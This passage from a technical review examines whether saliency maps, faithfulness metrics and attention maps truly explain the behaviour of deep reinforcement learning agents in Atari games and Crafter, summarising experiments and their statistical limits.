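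Both agents usually coped when the researchers launched the ball at angles that might never have come up in training, but they were weak at aiming. With a nearly vertical ball, the better-trained agent sometimes kept bouncing it straight up and down from the middle of the paddle without making progress.

In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the area above the player's ship was often bright and suggested that attending to it might help the agent tell whether it was protected from enemy fire. When Tosch and colleagues removed two of the three shields, and then all three, their agent kept spending its time in the same parts of the screen. This is weaker evidence than the tunnel test because they used a different agent and because random moves also score fairly well in their version of the game.

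### False scores in Amidar

In Amidar, the number showing the score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues thought of two explanations: the agent might have linked a rising score with reward, or it might be using the score to look up its next move in a memorised routine. They changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded 50 runs of each, for up to 1,000 time steps. They then calculated how closely the change in the agent's reward tracked the change in the saliency of the score:

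| What the agent saw | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random score from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Score fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Score starting at 3,000 and falling by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two changes had a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation. Under all four changes, the agent played very differently and earned less, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course.

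The main text of *Exploratory Not Explanatory* describes the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant for all but one of the changes, but its appendix gives p-values well below 0.001 for three of the four. The significance matters little, because with 1,000 time steps even a correlation of 0.07 is significant at the 5% level, and neighbouring time steps are so alike that they hardly count as separate observations. The largest object-map correlation, 0.274, accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. After early deaths, the researchers froze the reward at its last value and set the saliency to zero, which lowers both numbers at once and may produce some of that correlation.

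The experiment also partly supports the saliency maps. They marked the score as important, and changing the score made the agent play worse, as it would if the agent used the score to find its place in a routine. The maps still highlighted the score when its content was nonsense, presumably because the agent was still reacting to it. But they could not show how the agent used the score.

### Moving the enemies

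The third claim came from an impression that enemies grow brighter as they approach the player. Atrey and colleagues first checked this in 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved the enemies closer to or farther from the player and measured the saliency again. In the table, a negative number means a nearer enemy was brighter, and an asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

| Enemy | Object map: correlation in play | Object map: slope when moved | Blur map: correlation in play | Blur map: slope when moved |
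|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.374* |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.013 | −0.191* | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.119* | −0.008 | −0.283* | −0.039 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.011 | −0.320* | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.033 | −0.217* | −0.083 |

(The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which is the value that fits the p-value of 0.35 printed next to it.)

The object maps don't support the impression. Their slopes disagree in sign in ordinary play and are close to zero when the researchers move the enemies themselves. The blur maps are less clear-cut than the paper's summary, which reports no correlation for them. In ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter when they were nearer. These results are highly significant, although distance accounts for only about 4% to 10% of the variation. A viewer could well have noticed this relation, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers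 moved the enemies. The exception is Enemy 1, with a p-value of 0.01, but ten tests will produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in ten. The gradient maps didn't respond to the moves at all.

If the link between an enemy's distance from the player and the saliency map is weak in ordinary play and fades under intervention, that suggests a common cause. Amidar's enemies walk fixed loops, so their distance from the player is correlated with the stage of the game, the state of the board and the score, any of which could affect the saliency map.

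### An unfaithful map or an unsupported story

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful as an exploratory tool for coming up with hypotheses, but can't be relied on as explanations. The experiments do not show that the maps are false.

The Breakout test assumes that the agent has learned the general idea of a tunnel. If it has, its network should treat a tunnel on the left and a tunnel on the right alike, and so should the map. When the map changes, either it is wrong about the network or the network never learned the general idea, in which case the changed map is accurate. Foley and colleagues tested agents that had only ever dug in one place, and such agents cannot be expected to react to a gap elsewhere. These were PPO agents, whereas the maps came from an A2C agent, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it makes the second explanation more likely.

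What the Breakout experiment did refute is the story that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. The Amidar score experiment showed that two different stories fit the same map. The enemy experiment showed that people had seen a pattern that was weak or absent. In all three cases, the faulty step was the one from the map to the explanation. To catch the map itself in an error, one would need a bright object that the agent ignores, or a dark one that it depends on. (Benchmarks that delete the highest-scoring pixels look for such errors more directly.)

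The evidence is also limited to two simple games and a single training algorithm, and Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary. They aimed to demonstrate a way of testing claims. Later work has found similar problems elsewhere.

The clearest later case is Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made saliency maps for agents trained with DQN and PPO. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested sensible play. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random moves. This change would hardly have affected a player who watches the ball. The agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, which the game moves to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the paddle and ball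 are more than 99% correlated. The researchers discovered this through a different agent, which chose its moves with a readable decision tree that compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position.

Delfosse and colleagues say that the result calls the faithfulness of such maps into question. However, the opponent's paddle was bright on the maps and the agents did depend on it, so the maps were accurate about the paddle. The error was to assume that the agents were following the ball because it was bright too. Hiding the paddle doesn't test whether the agents also depended on the ball, so the maps may or may not have been accurate about it.

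Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of testing to more than 33 games. They made over 224 variations by overwriting selected cells of the original game's memory while it runs, rather than rewriting the games. They tested several algorithms on 15 variations, most of which make the game easier. Even the most robust of the standard agents, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15. They did not measure saliency, but their results bear on the Breakout question. If agents so often fail after a small change to the game, a faithful method should produce a map that also changes.

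### Comparing agents instead of reading single maps

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) offer a more constructive reply in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They accept the criticism that people look at a few maps and make up a story, and they try to use the maps in a way that leaves less room for invention. They total the saliency for each object, follow the totals through training, compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the comparison with other saliency methods, and check the result against the agents' behaviour. They call an object's share of the total saliency its "attention", which is unrelated to attention weights.

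Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which they run in two stages, first from the output to the units of the last hidden layer and then from those units to the pixels. The score of object $o$ is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\,R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is a fixed set of 50 frames and $S$ contains the units that account for at least 90% of the output. $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, and $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of all the object's pixels to that unit. Suppose two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the bricks account for half of the first and a quarter of the second. The bricks then score 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4 on that frame.

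For Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns. Early in training, all of them shifted from the bricks and the score towards the ball and the paddle, before their results had noticeably improved. By the end, the bricks had about 60% of the total in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but only about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. The final scores would not have revealed this difference, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points (DQN reached about 200).

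Based on these totals, changing the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents much more than the A2C and PPO agents. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the other two played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which cover a similar number of pixels, and this hurt none of the agents. In the survey, 43 of the 46 claims lacked this kind of evidence.

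To find the cause, they also varied the size of DQN's replay buffer from 100 to 1 million entries. The buffer stores past experience, which the agent learns from repeatedly during training. The bricks' share rose from about 25% with the smaller buffers to about 60% with the larger ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is not the whole explanation.

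The recolouring test supports the modest claim that some agents depend on how the bricks look. It does not show what they use the bricks for, so it adds no support for the tunnel story. The low share in A2C agents is consistent with the idea that the A2C agent in the earlier experiment never learned to aim at gaps in the wall, but an agent could ignore the colour of the bricks and still respond to their arrangement.

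Beylier and colleagues built a version of Pong with a second ball. In one variant, the second ball was a distraction that never affected the reward. In another, the agent gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. They trained 50 A2C agents on each variant. The profiles of the two groups were almost completely separate, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Agents in the first group gave the larger share to the ordinary ball, and agents in the second group gave it to the second ball.

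They then put 20 agents from each variant through 100 trials in which an agent could reach one ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share of saliency. Those trained with the distracting ball still sometimes went for it, as the leftover saliency on it suggested, although it had never earned them any reward. Swapping the colours of the balls made no difference. The reward may not explain the whole difference between the groups, because the second ball bounced off the opponent's paddle in the first variant but passed through it in the second.

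An object's share of a saliency map partly reflects its size. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, it received a much larger share even in an untrained network. A wall of bricks takes up a lot of the screen, so a 60% share would mean little on its own. Comparing agents on the same frames gets around this problem, because the difference between 60% and 20% is much harder to explain by size.

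The choice of saliency method matters in the same way. In the Pong experiments, gradient maps, blur maps and SmoothGrad, a smoothed gradient method, put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, which contains no objects. In Breakout, SmoothGrad also gave the bricks a larger share of the saliency for A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. Even so, all four methods showed the strong preference of DQN and QR-DQN agents for the bricks, and all four matched each of the two groups of Pong agents to the correct ball. The methods agreed less in a third experiment, in which a simulated arm had to press the correct button. Relevance propagation showed that agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons a significantly larger share than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009). Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive.

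This approach trades detail for reliability. The profile averages 50 frames, so it describes how an agent generally plays and cannot explain a particular move. In A2C and PPO agents, the last hidden layer feeds both the action choice and the state-value estimate, so a large share for the bricks could mean that they affect the agent's actions or only the points it expects. The method also requires someone to list the objects in advance. Distances and speeds are not objects and have no pixels of their own, yet the readable Pong agent used the gap between two paddles.

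## Measuring whether an explanation matches the agent

Testing a claim by changing the game is slow because someone has to read the saliency map, write down a claim, think of a change that would test it, and find a version of the game that allows the change. Huber and colleagues also point out that in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* both the claims and the checks relied on people inspecting maps. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that a program can run on thousands of screens. One test scrambles the agent's network to see whether the map changes. Another uncovers parts of the screen in the order the map ranks them, and a third uses the explanation to predict what the agent will do.

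### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
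4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods on image classifiers, including Inception v3, by replacing the networks' learned weights with random ones in stages. Plain gradient maps changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map at every stage, even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Such a map contains almost no information about what the network learned, though a person who sees the neat outline of a bird in it may find it convincing.

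Some methods gave a mixed result. One of them multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial Q}{\partial x}$$

When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, the bird was still recognisable in maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input, although the signs of the scores no longer bore any relation to the original ones. The picture shows through because the brightness $x$ stays the same while the gradient becomes random. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so it scores zero whatever the weights are. Since most Atari games have a dark background, the objects will stand out even on the map of an untrained agent. In networks without bias terms (constants added at each unit), a simple form of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input.

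Huber and colleagues applied the sanity check to perturbation methods, which, as far as they knew, nobody had tested this way on any kind of model. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, took 1,000 states from each game, and compared five methods: occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. Most of the maps depended clearly on the learned weights, but those from the blur method barely changed when the researchers randomised the output layer. This is a serious fault because the output layer turns what the network has detected into a preference for one action over another.

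Huber and colleagues tried two fixes. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made almost no difference. When they kept the blur but measured only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, the maps depended far more on the output layer. The fault was therefore in the original formula, which adds up the changes for all the actions.

A made-up network with two hidden units shows why. The Q-value of action 1 equals the first unit, and the Q-value of action 2 equals the second. Hiding patch A lowers the first unit by 2, and hiding patch B lowers the second unit by 1. The blur formula gives A a score of ½ × 2² = 2 and B a score of ½ × 1² = 0.5. Swapping the output weights makes action 1 depend on the second unit and action 2 on the first, but the blur scores are still 2 and 0.5 because the formula ignores which action each change belongs to. On a map for action 1 alone, the swap changes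 A's score from 2 to 0 and B's from 0 to 1. Random weights don't preserve the blur scores exactly, but on average each score stays in proportion to how much its patch disturbs the hidden units, so the patches keep roughly the same order.

LIME also did poorly on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares the edges in two maps. Huber and colleagues think this result is misleading. LIME cuts each screen into the same patches before and after the scrambling, so its maps have hard edges in the same places even when the scores inside the patches are completely different.

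An unfaithful map can pass the check. For example, a faithful map flipped from left to right points to the wrong side of the screen, but it still passes because it changes as much as the original when someone scrambles the network. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check only to find methods that do not work at all.

Failing the check can also be weak evidence against a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used. If an image contains a single object, a good map of the trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both outline it. The paper used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation marked the object that mattered and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed, as did plain gradients.

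### Uncovering the highest-ranked pixels first

Measuring faithfulness more directly requires checking whether the pixels a map ranks highest affect the agent's output. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the masking method of the same name, proposed two ways to do this for image classifiers. In the deletion test, a program gradually covers the image, starting with the highest-ranked pixels. If the map is good, the output should fall quickly. In the insertion test, the program starts with the whole image covered and uncovers the pixels in the same order, and the output should rise quickly.

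Huber and colleagues used only insertion because they thought deletion was too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. Their program starts with a fully masked screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the total. After each step, it feeds the screen to the agent and records the output for the action the agent chose on the complete screen. The score is the area under the curve of these outputs.

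Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 10 on the complete screen and 0 on the masked one, and the program uncovers the screen in three steps. If the map ranks the ball first, the Q-values might be 0, 8, 9 and 10, which average 6.75. If it ranks the background first, they might be 0, 0, 1 and 10, which average 2.75. Both sequences start and end at the same values, so the averages differ only because the pixels are uncovered in a different order.

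The researchers covered the screen with either black or random noise and recorded either the Q-value or the advantage, which makes four variants of the test.

### Different maps for the situation and the choice

The Q-value is the sum of the state-value and the advantage, and an object can raise one while lowering the other. In the Enduro example, the car scored −1 for steering left. If removing it leaves the policy's probabilities the same, the state-value rises from 6.8 to about 9, while the advantage of steering left falls from 1.2 to about zero. The car therefore makes the situation worse by 2.2 but makes steering left better, compared with the alternatives, by 1.2, and these two effects add up to the −1. A planner would need the 1.2 to understand why the agent steered left and the 2.2 to judge how much danger it was in.

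Other objects, such as the displayed score, may mainly affect the state-value, since the score is a good indicator of how well the game is going. Occlusion, the blur method, RISE and LIME regularly highlighted the score. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted it, because SARFA ignores changes that affect all actions equally.

Huber and colleagues used the Q-value to test how well a map captures the state-value, and used the advantage to test how well it captures the choice of action. The table gives the best method for each game and variant, followed by the score of a random map.

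| Game | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise | Q-value, black | Advantage, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | RISE 1.10; random 0.85 | RISE −0.01; random −0.22 | Occlusion 3.08; random 0.53 | SARFA 1.70; random 0.06 |
| Breakout | LIME −0.48; random −2.21 | RISE 0.85; random −0.76 | LIME 7.48; random 2.13 | LIME 0.71; random 0.07 |
| Frostbite | RISE 0.92; random 0.88 | Blur 0.38; random 0.40 | Occlusion 5.65; random 0.51 | SARFA 1.22; random 0.16 |
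| Space Invaders | RISE −0.39; random −1.10 | LIME 0.87; random 0.89 | LIME 1.11; random 0.56 | SARFA 0.59; random 0.13 |

No method did well on every variant. With black masking, the best maps were far better than random ones, and SARFA best captured the choice of action in three of the four games. With noise, the same SARFA maps did worse than random ones on the advantage in all four games. In Frostbite, they scored 0.20, while random maps scored 0.40.

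In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method on the advantage with noise masking, but only by a tiny margin. Scores vary so much between states that even an average over 1,000 independent states would be uncertain by about 0.04 in Frostbite and 0.13 in Space Invaders. The safer conclusion is that these scores do not distinguish the methods' maps from random ones. In Pac-Man with black masking, SARFA's lead over random maps, 1.70 against 0.06, is much too large to be due to chance.

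Extra runs showed that the scores depend heavily on how a method perturbs the screen. The occlusion and SARFA maps in the table were made with black patches. When the researchers made new SARFA maps with blurred patches, the advantage score with noise rose to 0.73 in Frostbite and 1.02 in Space Invaders, above the random maps. Occlusion maps made with grey patches also beat the random maps with noise in these two games, scoring 0.66 and 1.04. But the switch to blurred patches lowered SARFA's score with black masking in Pac-Man from 1.70 to 0.23. Huber and colleagues conclude that each map shows only the agent's sensitivity to a particular kind of perturbation.

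High scores can also be misleading. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by its value on the complete screen, so every Q-value curve ends at 1. If the area is an average over the steps, as it appears to be, occlusion could score 3.08 in Pac-Man only if the agent valued many half-covered screens far above the complete one. The team also found that their agents sometimes gave the fully masked screen a higher value than the original. In such cases, a map scores well for finding pixels that produce high Q-values on screens that never occur in play.

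*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) makes a related criticism of insertion for image classifiers. Insertion starts from a blank picture that is far from any real input, whereas deletion starts from the real picture and stays closer to it. The paper also found that insertion favours maps that spread their scores widely, while deletion favours sharply focused ones, and it attributes RISE's strong insertion results to this preference. The same preference may partly explain RISE's good results on Atari.

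### Predicting the agent's next action

Insertion needs a ranking of pixels, so it cannot score an explanation written in sentences. Simulation can score one by having a reader use it to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, then running the agent to check the prediction. If the explanation describes the agent correctly, the reader should be able to predict what it does.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench. It is based on Crafter, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, and uses three DQN policies trained with different rewards. Diamond Seeker earns extra for achievements related to diamonds, Item Hoarder earns extra for a large inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Knowing how people usually play Crafter is therefore not enough to explain any of them. Each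 of the 41 scenarios combines a policy, a state and a question, such as why the agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword, or when it will sleep.

The scoring has three steps:

1. A language model reads the state, the question and the explanation, and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim taken from the explanation, an edit to the state, and the action that the agent should take after the edit.
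2. A program makes each edit and runs the agent on the result.
3. The score is the share of the five predictions that match the agent's actual actions.

For example, if an explanation attributes an attack on a zombie to the agent's good health, the language model might lower the agent's health and predict that the agent will step left instead. Whether the explanation passes this test depends on what the agent actually does.

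Kim and colleagues compared several ways of producing the explanations. Language models could use four tools: SHAP, a search for changes that would alter the agent's action, a summary of the most important moments in the game, and an editor that changes the state and shows what the agent then does.

| How the explanation was produced | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown directly, without the state editor | 0.26 | 0.20 |
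| Language model without tools | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Language model using the tools freely | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Language model following fixed steps: plan, use tools, write | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| The same steps, then a general review of the draft | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| The same steps, then a test of each claim | 0.97 | 0.46 |

Giving the language model access to tools barely improved on its guesses. The model rated its own explanations and gave them nearly the maximum scores for fluency and relevance, but fewer than one in five of the predictions drawn from them came true.

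Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), the method in the last row, splits the draft into separate claims and notes the evidence for each. For every doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests that could contradict it. Suppose the draft claims that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX drops or rewrites the claim. If the result is unclear, FAX leaves the claim out or marks it as uncertain. Only the state editor and the search for action-changing edits can supply this test evidence, because both run the agent itself, while SHAP can only suggest claims to test.

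The review in the fifth row served as a control. The language model reconsidered the same drafts without testing anything, and their faithfulness did not change. When Kim and colleagues scored both versions together, FAX scored 0.22 higher on average and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. The improvement therefore came from questioning the agent rather than from rewriting the drafts.

A score of 0.46 means that, on average, slightly more than two of the five predictions drawn from an explanation came true. It doesn't mean that 46% of the explanation's statements are true, because a prediction has to name the exact action and can fail if the language model reasons badly from a correct explanation. The score also varies with the language model used and between rounds of scoring with the same model. FAX scored 0.28 with a smaller model and 0.40 in a second round with the original one, although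 it came first each time. The score is useful for comparing methods under the same conditions, but much less useful for judging a single explanation.

The test may also favour FAX. The predictions come from the explanation itself, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. If an explanation reports what the agent did after a particular edit, the language model can also repeat that edit and predict the known result. Kim and colleagues gave less credit for such copying in separate tests on tabular data, but not in the scoring they describe for Crafter. They also acknowledge that they did not run a control that gave the other methods the same number of extra agent runs without aiming them at specific claims.

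The agent receives a list of 104 named features rather than a picture, and the editor changes this list without running the game. The edits are therefore not quite interventions on game state, and they can create combinations that Crafter would never produce. The test also checks only the next action, so a claim about the agent's long-term plan passes or fails on a single step.

The tests on tabular data show how simulation can mislead. The task was to predict in which direction an edit would move a classifier's output, where chance is 0.5. FAX scored 0.70, but a language model that never consulted the classifier scored 0.74 because it knew, for instance, that high glucose suggests diabetes. Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. FAX then scored 0.71, while the language model without access fell (to 0.60 in their table and 0.68 in their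 text). Before the change, a plausible explanation had scored as a faithful one because the classifier happened to work as people would expect. A plausible explanation of a military agent trained on sensible tactics could be mistaken for a faithful one in the same way.

### Measures that rank explanations differently

The scores from these tests often disagree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues examined such measures in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They trained one classifier on small colour photographs and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images.

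The researchers first covered the most relevant pixels, which should make the classifier's output fall quickly. They then repeated the test starting with the least relevant pixels, which should leave the output nearly unchanged. The two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders, whereas a sound measure would rank them in roughly the same order both times. The edge detector was among the best in the least-relevant-first test, although it uses no information from the network. It gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting over them with an average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

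The rankings also changed from image to image. Their agreement reached at most 0.48 on a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A method with the best average could therefore easily give one of the worst maps for the next image. Tomsett and colleagues stress that this matters when someone wants to base a decision on a single output, as a commander with one recommended plan would. They tested only one network on one task, so they present the result as proof only that such measures can fail.

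Part of the problem is the masking, and newer work on medical images suggests that it distorts results most when the masking value lies far outside the range of the data. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran two deletion tests on a network that classifies breast scans, using the same saliency maps in both. When they covered patches with a black far darker than anything in the scans, a random order scored 0.355 and the six saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 (lower is better). When they used the darkest value in each scan instead, the random order scored 0.476 and the best method 0.323.

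This fits the Atari results, although in that study masking with black distinguished the methods and masking with noise did not. A black patch on an Atari screen looks like empty background, but random noise doesn't look like anything in the game. In both studies, the test was much worse at telling good maps from random ones when the mask was unlike anything the network had seen.

Poolpol and colleagues also found a fault similar to the one in the blur formula. They tested Grad-CAM, a gradient method that uses the network's internal features, by removing the covered patches from the network's calculation entirely. Grad-CAM scored 0.336 when it explained one particular diagnosis. When they averaged its maps over all three possible diagnoses, the score worsened to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order.

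Better masking would not remove every disagreement, however. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that some measures differ because they test different claims. Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the features different weights:

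| Weights given to the four features | Error in predicting the single-feature changes (lower is better) | Output lost when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Output lost when the top two features are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of every single-feature change, but its top two features give an output of only 1 on their own, because the features work in combination. This example has no noise or measurement error, so more data would not settle which explanation is most faithful.

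Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation means. "These features matter" can mean that the output depends on them, which a deletion test checks, or that they are enough to support the output, which an insertion test checks. The choice between the two has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to people whose applications they reject. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more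 than correcting either problem in the notice. The notice is therefore poor advice for the applicant, even though the Shapley values divide responsibility for the score correctly.

The difference between state-value and advantage fits this account well. Someone who asks how good the agent's position is wants different facts from someone who asks why it made a move, and each can choose the matching test. The choice between masking with black and masking with noise does not fit, because no user wants to know how an agent would respond to a screen full of noise. The mask is meant to represent the object's absence, and some masks do this worse than others. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of what faithfulness means or a source of error in measuring it. For game-playing agents, a benchmark could avoid the problem by removing the object within the game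 instead of masking it.

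## Displaying an agent's attention weights

Saliency maps come from calculations that the agent doesn't make while it plays. Some researchers instead build an attention layer into the network before training, so that they can display the attention weights the agent uses. Mott, Zoran and colleagues did this for Atari games in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), and some air-combat agents have similar displays.

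### How an attention layer works

In the agent by Mott and colleagues, a vision network turns the screen into a grid of regions and computes two lists of numbers for each one. The value holds the information that the region can pass on, and the key serves as a label for it. A third list, the query, comes from the agent's memory of the game so far. The layer compares the query $q$ with each key $k_i$ by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It then uses the softmax function to turn these matches into weights, and adds up the values $v_i$ in those proportions:

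$$w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad a = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Suppose an Enduro screen has only four regions, the query is (2, 1), and each value is a single number:

| Region | Key | Match with query | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road ahead | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Left lane | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.11 | 10 | 1.10 |
| Score | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 |
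| Sky | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 1, and the layer passes on the total of the last column, 2.11. The road ahead would be by far the brightest region on an attention map, which shows only the weights. But the left lane contributes more to the total because its value is larger.

Mott and colleagues' agent has a grid of 27 by 20 regions and makes four queries at each moment of play, each of which produces an attention map. The part of the network that picks the action receives the four weighted sums, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, but no other view of the screen. If a region's weight is close to zero on all four maps, almost nothing passes from it to the action at that moment. A low value on a saliency map doesn't guarantee this. Mott and colleagues add that saliency maps can miss decisions based on something being absent, because blurring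 an empty corridor, for example, barely changes the picture. An attention map can show that the agent used that corridor in its decision.

The guarantee applies to regions of the grid, however, which do not correspond exactly to regions of the screen. Each grid region represents 8 by 8 pixels but is computed from a patch of about 36 by 36, because the network's filters overlap. The vision network also has its own memory, which mixes each region with its neighbours at every step. Information can cross the whole grid in 26 steps, or less than two seconds of play, so a bright region may contain information from elsewhere on the screen. Later layers can also multiply one of the weighted sums by zero, in which case its map has no bearing on the move.

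Overlapping filters also shift the map, so the bright spots no longer line up with the objects when a program enlarges the grid to fit the screen, as Pham and Cangelosi (2025) show in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*. For the first layer of a standard Atari network, their formula gives a shift of up to about 4 pixels on a screen 84 pixels wide, more than the width of the ball in Pong. Their own network uses only non-overlapping filters before it computes the weights, so each weight belongs to a definite patch of the screen and its location is accurate. Later layers can still ignore that patch.

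### What researchers saw in the maps

Mott and colleagues trained their agent on 57 Atari games. Its median score was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a similar network without attention. The attention maps were usually bright at the player, the enemies and the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the bright areas ran along the corridors ahead of the player, which the researchers interpreted as the agent scanning possible routes. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they saw bright spots some distance from the player, which they called "trip wires". The agent moved when a ball or bullet crossed one.

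The researchers tested their maps more than most do. In Seaquest, they pasted a picture of a fish into the frames at a time and place where none appears in training. The map highlighted the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish was not in the game itself, so the agent turned back and fired again. The agent receives the screen only through its attention layer, so information about the fish must have passed through that layer. But an agent without one might also have fired at the fish. The test shows that this agent can respond to a new enemy, but provides less evidence about whether the map explains that response.

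In a second test, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest on its map to zero and scaled up the rest. The agent's score was 88% of normal in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with margins of error of 11 to 29 percentage points. The agent can therefore largely do without the dark areas. The trip-wire claim is about the bright areas, and testing it would mean setting the weight at the trip wire to zero and checking whether the agent still dodges the bullet. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that their maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story".

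In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added a smaller attention layer to a standard network and trained it on six games. They left out the step that makes the weights add up to 1 because including it lowered the average score in five of the games. One version scored about as well as the standard network but produced coarse maps. Another produced sharp maps but often played much worse, scoring 866 instead of 6,949 in the shooting game BeamRider. The researchers partly blame a step that adds up the features over the whole screen, which discards their locations.

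When the sharp-map agent finished a tunnel in Breakout, its attention moved to the end of the tunnel. Nikulin and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent sees shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. For the coarse-map agent, they suggested only that it aims wherever it has already broken through. In Seaquest, the attention map highlighted the oxygen gauge as the air ran low and the submarine rose. Refilling the gauge while the submarine is still deep would be an easy way to test whether the low gauge causes the agent to surface. Such tests were rare. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* found no experiment behind any of the nine attention-based claims in its survey.

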